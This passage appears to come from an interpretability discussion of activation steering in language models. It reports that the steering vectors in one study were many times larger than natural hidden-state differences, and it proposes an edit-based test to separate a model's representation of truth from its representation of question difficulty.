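Ordinary steering can change a model's behaviour by putting it in a state that it never reaches on its own, so its success is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Shih and colleagues steered two models towards tasks such as translating English into Spanish. The steering vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the hidden states for prompts that demonstrated the task properly and prompts that scrambled it. When the vectors were scaled down to that size, they had little effect.

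A similar test could help separate truth from difficulty. Suppose a researcher edits a hidden state, at a natural scale, to make a false statement "true". The model should become more likely to say yes when asked whether the statement is true, and less likely to say yes when asked whether it is false. Its estimate of how many people would get the question right should stay the same. An edit to difficulty should change that estimate but not the model's answers about whether the statement is true or false.

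None of the steering studies described here made this comparison. Without it, a change in accuracy or in a single answer could come from truth, difficulty or both. If one edit changed both the verdicts and the estimate, the direction might mix truth and difficulty, or the model's verdict might itself depend on how hard the question seems. Editing each variable separately, with directions fitted to balanced data, would help show which explanation is right.
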